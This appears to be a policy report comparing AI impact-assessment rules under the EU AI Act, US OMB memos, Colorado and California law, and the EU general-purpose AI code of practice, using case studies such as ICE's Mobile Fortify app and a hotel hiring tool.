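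The ban on averaging prevents low ratings from hiding a serious risk. Suppose the bank rates the risk to non-discrimination as very high, consumer protection as medium, and data protection and access to a remedy as low. If it converted these levels to 4, 2, 1 and 1, the average would be 2, or medium, and the summary would not show the very high risk. With separate ratings, the bank has to address discrimination however well it protects applicants' data. Canada's points total does not provide this safeguard.

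Levels may not show how much a safeguard helps. Wrongly refusing 300 people and wrongly refusing 1,000 could both count as "high", so a safeguard that prevents 700 wrongful refusals might not change the rating. The bank can show the improvement by putting the number, and the test it came from, next to the level.

The note builds on Mantelero's earlier publications, including his 2024 proposal for the main elements of a FRIA template. APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, credits him with leading the group that developed Catalonia's FRIA model. According to Rijo (2026), *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*, the authority released a free desktop program for deployers in October 2026 that rates four risk indicators for each affected right. A small town without AI specialists could use such a program to structure its analysis, but someone would still have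 to judge how severe each harm is.

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the Danish Institute for Human Rights published in December 2025 together with the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), takes a broader approach. It is mainly for public authorities, divides the process into five phases and includes a questionnaire. According to CADE's *ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights publish guide*, it is meant to turn the legal requirements into meaningful governance rather than a formal compliance exercise.

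These approaches leave open how much weight to give experts relative to the people affected. At a meeting on FRIA guidance in Vienna in October 2024, Mantelero stressed the importance of expert assessment, according to the Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRA Expert Meeting on Assessing High-Risk AI* (2025). In a policy brief, CECU (2025) wants affected people and groups to take part from the start and have real influence over decisions. The two positions are partly compatible, since Mantelero's note has a section on participation and CECU also wants experts in fundamental rights, technology and the sector concerned to be involved.

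In the bank's case, a statistician could establish that the system refuses too many recent immigrants, while an immigrants' association might know that many of those refused then borrow at much higher interest. The bank needs the first fact to judge the likelihood of harm and the second to judge its severity. A recital of the act suggests involving such groups, but Article 27 does not require it.

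### The burden on deployers

One objection to the FRIA is that it adds another long document to those that organisations already prepare. According to the amending law, the burden of complying with the act has been "heavier than expected" because of late standards and unfinished national arrangements for the act as a whole. Those problems are a reason for delay, but only weak evidence that the FRIA itself is too burdensome.

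FRA interviewed providers, deployers and experts for a 2025 report and found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. A shorter form would not solve this, but guidance and worked examples might, so the explanatory notice is at least as important as the template.

Supporters of the duty can answer that much of the paperwork overlaps. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2025) compares the information involved in the two assessments to help designers build tools that reuse it. The 2026 amendments support such reuse in law. The bank could copy its descriptions of the loan process, the applicants and many of its data security measures.

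A DPIA will probably save less work on the analysis of other rights. It should already look beyond data protection, but Mantelero argues that in practice it gives other rights limited attention, and that organisations tend to justify their decisions in data protection terms. For example, a bank might write that it collects only the data it needs and deletes it after five years, which could be true even if its system discriminates against people with a short credit history. The bank would still have to assess the risk of discrimination, whatever form it used.

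### Weak enforcement

Critics also doubt that the duty will change what deployers do. The bank must notify the authority of its results but does not need approval before it starts using the system. CECU objects that the procedural safeguards are minimal. In its policy brief, it calls for published results, FRIAs that can lead an organisation to halt a deployment, and authorities with enough resources to review assessments and act when deployers do not comply.

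The penalties for failing to carry out a FRIA are less clear than those for breaching other duties. The act's main list of fines for companies covers deployers' general duties under Article 26 but omits Article 27, which requires the FRIA. Member States can still penalise a missing FRIA, because the act requires them to set penalties for any infringement. These may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures, so they could vary by country. The AI Office can impose fines for breaches outside the main list, but only for certain systems, such as those whose provider also developed the underlying model. It cannot fine a bank that only buys its credit-scoring software.

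Public authorities must enter a summary of their FRIA's findings in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. A private bank does not have to, so an applicant it turns down may never find out what the bank knew about the system's errors.

Other public bodies can obtain the documents, which partly answers these criticisms. Under the amended Article 77, authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can request any documentation created under the act if they need it for their work. They send the request to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body investigating the bank could see both the FRIA and the provider's test reports, including reports the bank had never received. This power is substantial, but it is likely to help most after someone has complained.

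Member States may also be able to require more of public-sector deployers than Article 27 does. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that the article sets only a minimum for these deployers, whereas the act fully harmonises the duties of providers so that AI products can circulate freely across the EU. If this is right, Spain could require its welfare agencies to publish their assessments in full or consult benefit claimants. It probably could not require every company that sells them software to hand over its red-team reports, so the agencies would have to negotiate for those in their contracts.

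## United States federal agencies

US federal agencies must write an impact assessment before they use a high-impact AI system, broadly one whose output is a main basis for decisions about people's rights, safety or access to services. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, set this rule in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known by its number, M-25-21. Like Canada's directive, the memo covers only the government's own use of AI. State laws, such as those in Colorado and California, place separate duties on companies.

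OMB issued M-25-21 on 3 April 2025 to replace M-24-10, its Biden-era memo. M-25-21 still applied in October 2026, when EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* described agencies' duties under it. Later documents are narrower. In August 2026, the government's personnel office issued a memo on AI in hiring, and *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported new purchasing terms that would start on 19 October.

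### What counts as high-impact

Under M-25-21, a use of AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for an agency decision or action with legal or other significant effects. These can be effects on civil rights, privacy, health, safety, critical infrastructure, or access to things such as housing, credit, jobs and government services. A use can qualify even if a human makes the final decision.

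M-25-21 also lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and hiring federal staff. An official can overturn the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition.

Whether a use counts as high-impact therefore depends largely on how an agency reads the words "principal basis". The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has a Palantir tool called ELITE that gives immigration officers addresses extracted from criminal records and warrants. DHS decided that ELITE was not high-impact because it only supplies addresses, which officers check before acting. But the tool could influence whose home officers visit first. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that in January 2026,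 DHS had 51 active high-impact uses and another 46 that it had presumed were high-impact but then determined were not.

Similarly, under OPM's hiring memo, AI that helps evaluate applicants probably does not need the extra safeguards (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*), although pre-employment screening is on OMB's list.

The memo does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its practices for high-impact AI. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them, but agencies must still apply the practices to them where practicable.

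### What the assessment must contain

Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for each high-impact use: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, a route to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. An agency that doesn't comply must stop using the AI. The impact assessment has seven required parts:

- the system's purpose and expected benefit, compared with the agency's existing process;
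- the quality of the data and the capability of the model, including any data on groups that discrimination law protects;
- the potential impacts on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, both of using the AI and of not using it, with planned countermeasures;
- a schedule for reassessment, and procedures for reassessing after significant modifications;
- the direct costs and expected savings;
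- comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system;
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

The signature makes the signer clearly responsible for the residual risk, but M-25-21 does not require agencies to quantify that risk or publish the assessment. The public gets a shorter account in the agency's AI inventory, an annual list of its AI uses. For deployed high-impact uses, OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to state whether they have completed an assessment and to describe the potential impacts.

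Agencies set their own reassessment schedules, but the definition of a significant modification is useful. It covers any update to the system, or change in how people use it, that alters its impact enough to make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. A supplier's new model could therefore trigger a reassessment even if the system still did the same job. Canada's directive is unclear on this case. A newly published attack fits the definition less clearly if the system has not changed, but agencies must also monitor for harm to a system's performance and security, so they should notice if the attack begins to work.

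### How testing enters the assessment

M-25-21 lists pre-deployment testing as a separate practice, ahead of the impact assessment. The memo does not expressly require agencies to include the test results in the assessment, but they will need those results to describe a model's capability or to support an expected benefit with figures.

The gap matters most for the independent reviewer, who is now required to examine only the assessment. M-24-10 also required the reviewer to see the results of real-world testing. If an agency writes that testing was satisfactory but omits the figures, the reviewer may have little to check.

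An agency without access to the model, code or data can still test the system by sending it queries and observing the answers, or by giving the supplier test data and receiving the results. The first method usually gives better evidence, since the second relies on the supplier to run the test and report the results accurately.

Neither memo M-25-21 nor its predecessor requires red-teaming. M-25-21 mentions adversarial manipulation, such as deliberately causing a system to misclassify an image, only as one factor that can create risk. Its predecessor encouraged agencies to require red-team results in contracts for generative AI and to defend systems against attacks specific to AI.

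M-25-21 requires agencies to use their existing process as a baseline, but only for the expected benefit. Suppose a veterans' hospital buys a tool that helps doctors read scans. The hospital could satisfy this part of the assessment by reporting that reading time falls from ten minutes to six. It might not report that doctors miss 4 percent of tumours with the tool and 3 percent without it. The part on potential impacts covers the effects of using and not using the AI, so a careful assessor would put both error rates there.

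### What changed from the 2024 memo

The two memos have similar structures, and both require agencies to comply or stop using the AI. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the full title of M-24-10, went further in several places:

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | No use unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | No such test |
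| Failures | Assess how the AI and the wider system could fail | No separate requirement |
| Differences between groups | Test for significant differences in performance | Describe data on protected groups and plan measures against unlawful discrimination |
| Review | At least yearly, with new real-world tests | On the agency's own schedule |
| People affected | Notice of adverse decisions; opt-out where practicable | Human review and appeal, when appropriate |
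| Extra time | OMB could grant up to one year | No extensions |
| Costs and risk acceptance | Not separate parts of the assessment | Both required |

M-24-10's requirements on group differences, notice and opting out applied only to AI that affected people's rights, and the opt-out requirement had exceptions, such as for fraud detection.

Dropping the test for group differences is probably the biggest loss for an impact assessment. Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women have a disease, and the hospital's tool misses it in 2 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women. That is 180 men and 110 women, or 2.9 percent of all patients with the disease. An agency that measured only this overall rate would not learn that the tool was more than five times as likely to miss the disease in women as in men. M-25-21 still requires measures against unlawful discrimination, but an agency that had not tested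 for a difference between groups would not know to correct it.

In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (*Berkeley Technology Law Journal*), Friedler and Selbst (2025) identify the two biggest changes from the 2024 memo as the lower priority of bias and equity and a more explicit move towards regulating AI as a matter of risk. They find the continuity more striking, given how much the two administrations disagreed about AI policy. Friedler contributed to the 2024 memo while at the White House, so she is not a neutral judge of its influence, but anyone can check the overlap by comparing the texts.

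### After the April 2026 deadline

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the practices. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a count based on OMB's combined data for 2025, lists 3,611 AI uses at 41 agencies, of which 445 are high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs has 215 of these, the Department of Justice 114 and DHS 55. Agencies gave the following answers about their safeguards:

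| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | – | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | – | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | – | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Only 37 of the 445 uses, or 8 percent, have a completed assessment on record. Agencies have to answer these questions only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so they did not necessarily break the rule in the other 408 cases. Among the 128 uses with an answer, 29 percent have a completed assessment. The combined data may also lack some of the updates that agencies later posted on their own websites.

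After the deadline, FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, contacted 28 agencies. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that Veterans Affairs had filled in the safeguard questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. Homeland Security, Justice, and Health and Human Services were among the departments that had not posted updates.

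Some agencies changed a system's status instead, which removed the need for an assessment. Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to development. The Department of Energy reclassified two, including Microsoft's Copilot office assistant, as not high-impact. That seems reasonable for software that mostly helps staff write documents, but other changes are harder to explain. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) found that, in the update DHS posted in July, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason. CBP had also deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to pilot status, although it had been operating since September 2025.

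Agencies rarely used waivers, which let a chief AI officer set aside a practice that would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must base a waiver on a written risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. FedScoop describes only one waiver, which the Department of Energy used to skip independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department did not need the waiver because it had classified the tool as not high-impact.

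The small number of waivers is weak evidence of compliance, since an agency can avoid all seven practices by reclassifying a system. Waivers may also become more common. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that DHS adopted a directive in October 2026 that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, even its bans on certain uses. OMB's conditions should still apply to the minimum practices, because a department cannot amend an OMB memo.

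### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE officers use to identify people. An officer photographs someone's face, fingerprints or identity document, and the app sends the images to CBP. CBP's systems compare them with government records, and the app shows the officer any possible matches. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reports that officers have used such searches while detaining suspected undocumented immigrants and American protesters.

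ICE deployed the app on 20 May 2025 and classified it as high-impact. More than eight months later, in January 2026, ICE's entry in DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* covered the required parts of an impact assessment as follows:

| Required part | ICE's public entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | Faster identification than searching several separate systems; no figures |
| Data and model | ICE did not train, test or evaluate the models; see CBP's entry |
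| Potential impacts | ICE will identify them during the impact assessment |
| Reassessment schedule | The inventory has no question on this |
| Costs | The inventory has no question on this |
| Independent review | In progress |
| Risk acceptance | The inventory has no question on this |

Testing, the fail-safe and the appeal process were also "in progress". The missing information on impacts is the most serious gap, because assessing impacts before deployment is meant to influence whether and how an agency uses a system. By January, officers had been using the app on people since the previous spring.

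The timing of the two memos made this possible. M-24-10 required agencies to have safeguards in place by 1 December 2024. In April 2025, OMB replaced it with M-25-21, which gave agencies another year to document compliance. ICE launched the app 47 days into that year. M-25-21 also requires agencies to complete an assessment before deploying a high-impact system, but it sets no earlier deadline for systems launched during the year.

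The app also shows how a single department can divide responsibility. CBP is the provider, using technology from the company NEC, and ICE is the deployer. ICE could reasonably rely on CBP's tests of the matching models, but it would still have to assess how its own officers take photographs and respond to a match, and what someone can do about a mistake.

A privacy assessment might have filled part of the gap. In November 2025, a coalition letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025) said ICE had not done one specifically for Mobile Fortify, although a preliminary review had found that the app required one.

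The deadline passed without a public update. In a version of the inventory dated 12 June 2026, DHS answered that it had established "sufficient monitoring protocols" for the app, but EconoTimes notes that the entry gives no monitoring results or accuracy figures. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found in February that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. That finding concerned whether DHS had filled in the form, which an agency can do by writing "in progress" in every box.

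A useful assessment would need the rate of false matches, and the size of the database strongly affects it. The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion face images. Suppose, with an invented figure, that the system wrongly matches two different people once in every ten billion comparisons. The chance of at least one false match for someone who is not in the database is:

**1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000,000)^1,200,000,000 ≈ 11 percent**

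If officers scanned 10,000 such people, about 1,100 would get a false match. With a test database of 12 million images, the same system would produce only about 12 false matches. CBP could therefore report an excellent result from a small test that provided little information about searches in the field.

The calculation assumes that comparisons are independent and that each search covers every image. CBP may search a smaller set, which would produce fewer false matches, but blurred photographs taken in the street could produce more. The number of people harmed also depends on whether officers check a match against a passport, which may catch most mistakes, or treat it as proof, in which case an error could lead to a wrongful detention.

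As a baseline, ICE could measure how often officers misidentify people when they use documents, questions and separate database searches. A red team could add harder cases, such as siblings, masks, or a person holding up someone else's photograph. M-25-21 requires a baseline comparison for the app's expected benefit, but lets ICE decide whether to compare errors or test the harder cases.

### The case for leaving agencies discretion

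The best argument for agency discretion is that federal uses of AI have little in common. Friedler and Selbst mention systems that detect invasive bullfrogs, assess veterans' risk of suicide and answer questions about government services. No single accuracy threshold or attack test would make sense for all three. Friedler and Selbst describe the OMB memos as "intermediate instruments", documents that turn the broad principles in executive orders into requirements agencies can act on. They must be specific enough for OMB to check compliance, but general enough for each agency to adapt.

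Agencies also have expertise that OMB lacks. Doctors at Veterans Affairs are better placed than OMB to decide how many missed tumours would be unacceptable and which patients a test should include. Detailed central rules could delay a tool that catches more tumours than doctors do alone. They could also lead agencies to spend time on tests better suited to other systems. OMB holds in M-25-21 that safeguards should be proportionate to the expected risk.

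These arguments support letting agencies decide how to test a system more strongly than letting them decide whether it needs safeguards at all. As with Canada's self-scored questionnaire, an agency benefits from classifying its own system lower. The chief AI officer both promotes the use of AI and oversees compliance, and these roles can conflict. Agencies' plans for handling high-impact uses varied widely, according to FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump*. The National Archives, for instance, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", as the National Law Review reports, while DHS has given its chief AI officer much broader powers.

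M-25-21 already contains a partial remedy. Where the law allows, agencies must publish a summary of each decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, with the reasons. DHS did this for a visa database, explaining that it served only as an advanced search tool. Critics could dispute that explanation, since the tool uses face recognition to help detect fraud. The inventory gave no reason for the decision on CBP's traveller identity tool. OMB could close this gap without prescribing any tests, by requiring the independent reviewer to approve each downgrade before the agency removes any safeguards.

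## Colorado and California: contents and update deadlines set by state law

US federal agencies set their own schedules for reassessing AI systems. A law Colorado passed in 2024 would have required companies to write an impact assessment every year and another within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. In May 2026, before those duties took effect, the legislature replaced the law with one that requires no impact assessment. California's privacy regulations have required businesses since January 2026 to assess the risks of certain automated decisions and to update the assessment within 45 days of a material change.

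Suppose a hotel chain uses an AI tool in Colorado and California to score job applicants' recorded video interviews. The tool rejects anyone below a set score, and 12,000 people apply in each state every year.

### Contents of Colorado's assessment

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A deployer's impact assessment had to include at least:

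- the system's purpose, intended uses, deployment context and benefits;
- any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken against them;
- the categories of data that go into the system, and what comes out;
- the categories of data the deployer used to customise it, if any;
- any metrics used to evaluate its performance and known limitations;
- transparency measures, such as telling people that the system is in use;
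- monitoring after deployment, and safeguards for users.

The deployer had to include only what it reasonably knew or could obtain. The risk analysis was narrower than in the other assessments because it concerned unlawful discrimination on grounds such as race, age, disability or limited English. If the hotel chain's tool misjudged one recording in ten because of poor internet connections, the assessment could leave this out unless a protected group was affected more than others.

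The act did not specify what deployers had to measure. The chain could have reported that the tool agreed with recruiters on 91 percent of applicants without checking that rate for people who speak English as a second language. It would then have had trouble defending its risk analysis, because lower scores for people with strong accents are easy to foresee. The act set no pass mark or baseline, so the chain did not have to compare the tool with its recruiters or with an earlier version.

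The attorney general could demand the assessment, but the public could not. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt if they used the system as the developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and gave consumers any comparable assessment the developer had supplied. A job applicant at a 30-person hotel might therefore have seen an assessment that an applicant at the large chain had no right to see.

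### Which changes required a new assessment

The 90-day deadline applied after an "intentional and substantial modification". The act defined this as a deliberate change to the system that "results in any new reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination".

Suppose the tool's supplier replaces the base model that turns speech into text. Because this change is deliberate, the chain has to reassess if it creates a new risk. For example, it has to reassess if the new model often mishears strong accents and the old one did not. But the first assessment might already have named accents as a risk, because the tool passed 40 percent of native speakers and 37 percent of other applicants. If the new model then lowers the second figure to 31 percent, the gap triples, yet the chain could argue that the risk is not new.

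The same test would apply to retraining the tool on new data. For example, training on two more years of hiring decisions might lead it to favor younger applicants. The act made an exception for systems that keep learning after delivery if the change came from this learning, the deployer had planned for it in the first assessment, and the technical documentation covered it. A chain that met these conditions could wait for the yearly assessment even if the tool had learned a bias in the meantime.

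Using the interviews to assess a new group of applicants could do more harm than either change to the software. If the chain began using them to hire kitchen staff, many of whom speak English as a second language, the accent problem would affect far more people. Read literally, however, the 90-day rule would not apply, because nobody would have changed the AI system. Nor would it apply if someone discovered a new trick for raising scores. After a modification, the deployer had to state how far its use of the system had departed from what the developer intended, but a departure alone did not start the 90-day period.

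These rules were still firmer than the EU's, under which the deployer decides when its assessment is out of date. But the 90 days ran from when the new version became available, so the chain could start using it before finishing the new assessment. At 12,000 applicants a year, the tool would evaluate about 3,000 people before that assessment was due. ISO/IEC 42005 recommends finishing the assessment before making the change.

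### Legal protection for red-teaming

The Colorado act offered companies a legal defence for acting on red-team findings, though it did not require red-teaming. If the attorney general sued, a company could defend itself by proving that it had discovered and cured the violation through red-teaming or other adversarial testing, feedback it had encouraged from users, or an internal review. It also had to prove that it otherwise complied with both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another recognised framework at least as strict.

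Testing alone therefore did not protect a company. If the hotel chain's testers found that the tool marked down applicants who mentioned using a wheelchair, the chain could claim the defence only if it fixed the problem and had the rest of its risk management in order. The same defence applied if a recruiter noticed the problem in an ordinary internal review, so companies had no particular reason under the act to choose red-teaming over cheaper methods.

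The defence made testing less risky for the company. A deployer that discovered its system had caused discrimination had to notify the attorney general within 90 days, so without some protection it might have preferred not to look for discrimination. A deployer that met all its duties, including the impact assessment, was also presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut this presumption. Neither protection applied to lawsuits under other laws.

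### What developers had to hand over

Colorado's 2024 act gave deployers a stronger claim to test evidence than the EU's rules on instructions for use. Developers had to describe how they had evaluated the system's performance and what they had done about discrimination before selling it. They also had to give deployers, as far as feasible, any other information they needed to complete an impact assessment, for example in a model card.

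Developers could withhold trade secrets and anything that would create a security risk for them. This exception might have covered working attacks in a red-team report, but probably not the attacks' success rate. If a developer learned from its own tests or a credible customer report that a system already in use had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell every deployer it knew of. The hotel chain could have learned this way of a problem that another employer had found.

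### How Colorado dropped the assessment

Governor Jared Polis had "reservations" about the act when he signed it, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). In an August 2025 special session, the legislature delayed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis set up a working group that October, and in March 2026 it proposed a replacement that the legislature adopted almost unchanged, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

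In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that singled out Colorado's law and set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Elon Musk's company X.AI also challenged the law in court. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general agreed to suspend enforcement while the court considered the company's request to block the law. A federal court then issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026).

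Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. It has no impact assessment requirement, no general duty of reasonable care and no red-team defence. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

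The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and does not separately postpone the 2024 requirements. Read literally, it leaves them in force from 30 June until the end of 2026. This has little practical effect, because only the attorney general can enforce them.

Developers will no longer have to tell deployers how they evaluated a system, but they must disclose its known limitations and risks, among other things. They must also notify deployers of any "material update", meaning a new version that they know, or should know, is likely to materially affect the system's results or its stated use. A new base model would normally qualify, and so would retraining that noticeably changes the scores. The hotel chain's decision to interview kitchen staff would not, because the developer didn't update the system. The 2024 act did not require such a general notice, so deployers may now hear about more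 changes than before, but they don't have to analyse how those changes affect applicants.

The 2026 act also keeps the term "intentional and substantial modification" but redefines it as a deliberate change that materially alters the system's intended, documented or contracted use. Under this definition, replacing a tool's speech model with one that rejects more people with accents is not a substantial modification if the tool still does the same job.

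Before suing, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The company gets this time even if someone else found the problem, which was not true of the old defence, so it has less reason to test. State anti-discrimination law still applies, and fault is divided between developer and deployer. In those cases, test records could be evidence of what each company knew.

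Colorado has a separate privacy law that requires data protection assessments for risky processing. ANA's *Data Risk Assessments* (2024) reproduces the state's rules, which call for a "genuine, thoughtful analysis" of each such activity. The 2026 act does not repeal those rules. But the privacy law generally excludes job applicants, so the hotel chain would probably not need an assessment under it for its interview tool.

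### The dispute over the assessment's cost and use

Businesses objected to the 2024 act's broad risk-management duties, particularly the impact assessment, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* says the act could cover tools for hiring, promotion, pay and performance reviews. Other critics said the duties would stifle innovation. The Trump administration argued that state laws on algorithmic discrimination hurt American competitiveness and push developers towards decisions based on race and sex.

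These were predictions, since the legislature acted before any company had to comply. A yearly assessment for each of several tools could be expensive, but the act would have reduced the cost for large employers by letting a company cover comparable systems in one document and reuse a similar assessment it had written for another law.

The best argument for the assessment is that individual notices cannot reveal a pattern. Under the 2026 act, a rejected applicant can learn that the hotel chain's tool scored the interview and ask a person to review the result. This may help that applicant more than an assessment they would never see. But the applicant cannot tell that the tool passes 40 percent of native speakers and 31 percent of everyone else. Only the chain or its supplier has the data to find this gap, and the new act does not require either to check for it.

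### California's risk assessments

California's rules are part of the regulations under its consumer privacy law, the CCPA. The state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, adopted them in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026 (see the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*). They cover businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about people, and those that process personal information to train such technology. The hotel chain and its supplier might therefore each need an assessment.

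The written report covers the purpose of the processing, the personal information involved, who has access to it, the benefits, the negative impacts and the safeguards. For an automated system, it also covers the system's logic, including assumptions or limitations, and how the business uses the outputs, according to the National Law Review. Employees whose jobs involve the processing have to take part in the assessment.

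A business must complete the assessment before it starts a new activity, but has until 31 December 2027 for activities that began before 2026. The later deadlines differ from those in Colorado's 2024 act:

| | Colorado's 2024 act | California's regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Regular update | New assessment every year | Review at least every three years |
| After a change | Within 90 days | As soon as feasible, and within 45 days |
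| Sent to the regulator | Only on request | Summary and attestation by 1 April of the following year; full report on 30 days' notice |
| Records | Three years after the system's last use | Five years, or as long as the processing continues if that is longer |

The first summaries, for 2026 and 2027, are due on 1 April 2028. Morgan Lewis' *CCPA Risk Assessment Requirements and Best Practices* (2026) gives the review and retention periods, and Alston & Bird (2026) gives the notice period for full reports.

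California's definition of a material change is also broader. According to myctrl.tools' *7155(a)(3)*, a change is material if it creates new negative impacts, makes known ones larger or more likely, or weakens the safeguards. When the new speech model widens the gap between native speakers and others from three points to nine, the hotel chain has to update its assessment even though it already knew about the risk. Retraining counts if it has a similar effect. Using the tool to hire kitchen staff would probably count too, because the rule covers changes to the whole processing activity, including its purpose, not only the software.

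It is less clear whether a published trick for raising scores would require an update. The trick weakens the chain's safeguards, but the chain could argue that its own processing has not changed. Even if an update were required, the chain would have 45 days from the date of the change, and the tool could judge about 1,500 applicants in that time.

### Testing under California's rules

Whether California requires an updated assessment depends on how a change affects people, but the regulations do not require businesses to measure those effects. An earlier draft required businesses to evaluate certain automated systems for error and discrimination, and to have policies and training to ensure that some systems work as intended and do not discriminate. The regulator deleted both requirements in May 2025, the National Law Review reports. It also dropped a requirement to explain how a business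 ensures the quality of the data, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board tees up new consultation*, so businesses now only have to identify and document the data.

As under the EU's rule, a chain that never compares pass rates could miss the need for an update. It could ask its supplier, since service providers must make relevant information available for the assessment and must not misrepresent facts, and this would help if the supplier had compared the rates. California does not require red-teaming either, and it has no equivalent of Colorado's red-team defence. Some businesses need a separate yearly cybersecurity audit, but that covers the security of personal information, not whether the interview tool is fair.

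EPIC's *CPPA Votes to Adopt Weak Cybersecurity, Risk Assessments, and ADMT Regulations* blames the changes on lobbying by large technology companies and others. The regulator's economic analysis estimated that the May 2025 draft would cost businesses 64 percent less than the previous version. But Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025) attributes most of the saving to the smaller number of businesses covered and to narrower, later cybersecurity audits, so the estimate is poor evidence that testing for error and discrimination was the expensive part.

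## The European code of practice for the most capable models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary commitments that helps developers of models with many uses, such as large language models, comply with the AI Act. The code's Safety and Security chapter, published on 10 July 2025, applies only to the most capable models. Companies that sign it must give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report for each model. The report explains what serious harm the model could do, how the company tested for it, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Unlike the Colorado and California rules, the chapter sets detailed requirements for testing.

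### Signatories and models

The chapter covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act uses this term for risks that come from the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely through products built on them. The usual threshold is 10^25 computing operations in training (TechStory).

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list. Many signatories have little to do under the Safety and Security chapter, because only a few companies develop models advanced enough to fall under it.

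Companies that don't sign the code must still obey the act and show compliance in another way. Signing doesn't prove compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, explains that only harmonised standards (official EU technical standards) create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

### Assessing a model without a single use

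A city that buys a chatbot for benefits questions can name the people it may affect. The developer of the underlying model can't, because its customers may use the model for anything from tax advice to chemistry lessons. A Model Report therefore begins with the model's abilities and asks how each could lead to harm. The text of the chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires every signatory to examine four risks:

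- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. The code's examples include discrimination and loss of privacy, but a company may conclude that its model poses neither as a systemic risk. A bank that uses the model to assess loans would still need its own fundamental rights impact assessment.

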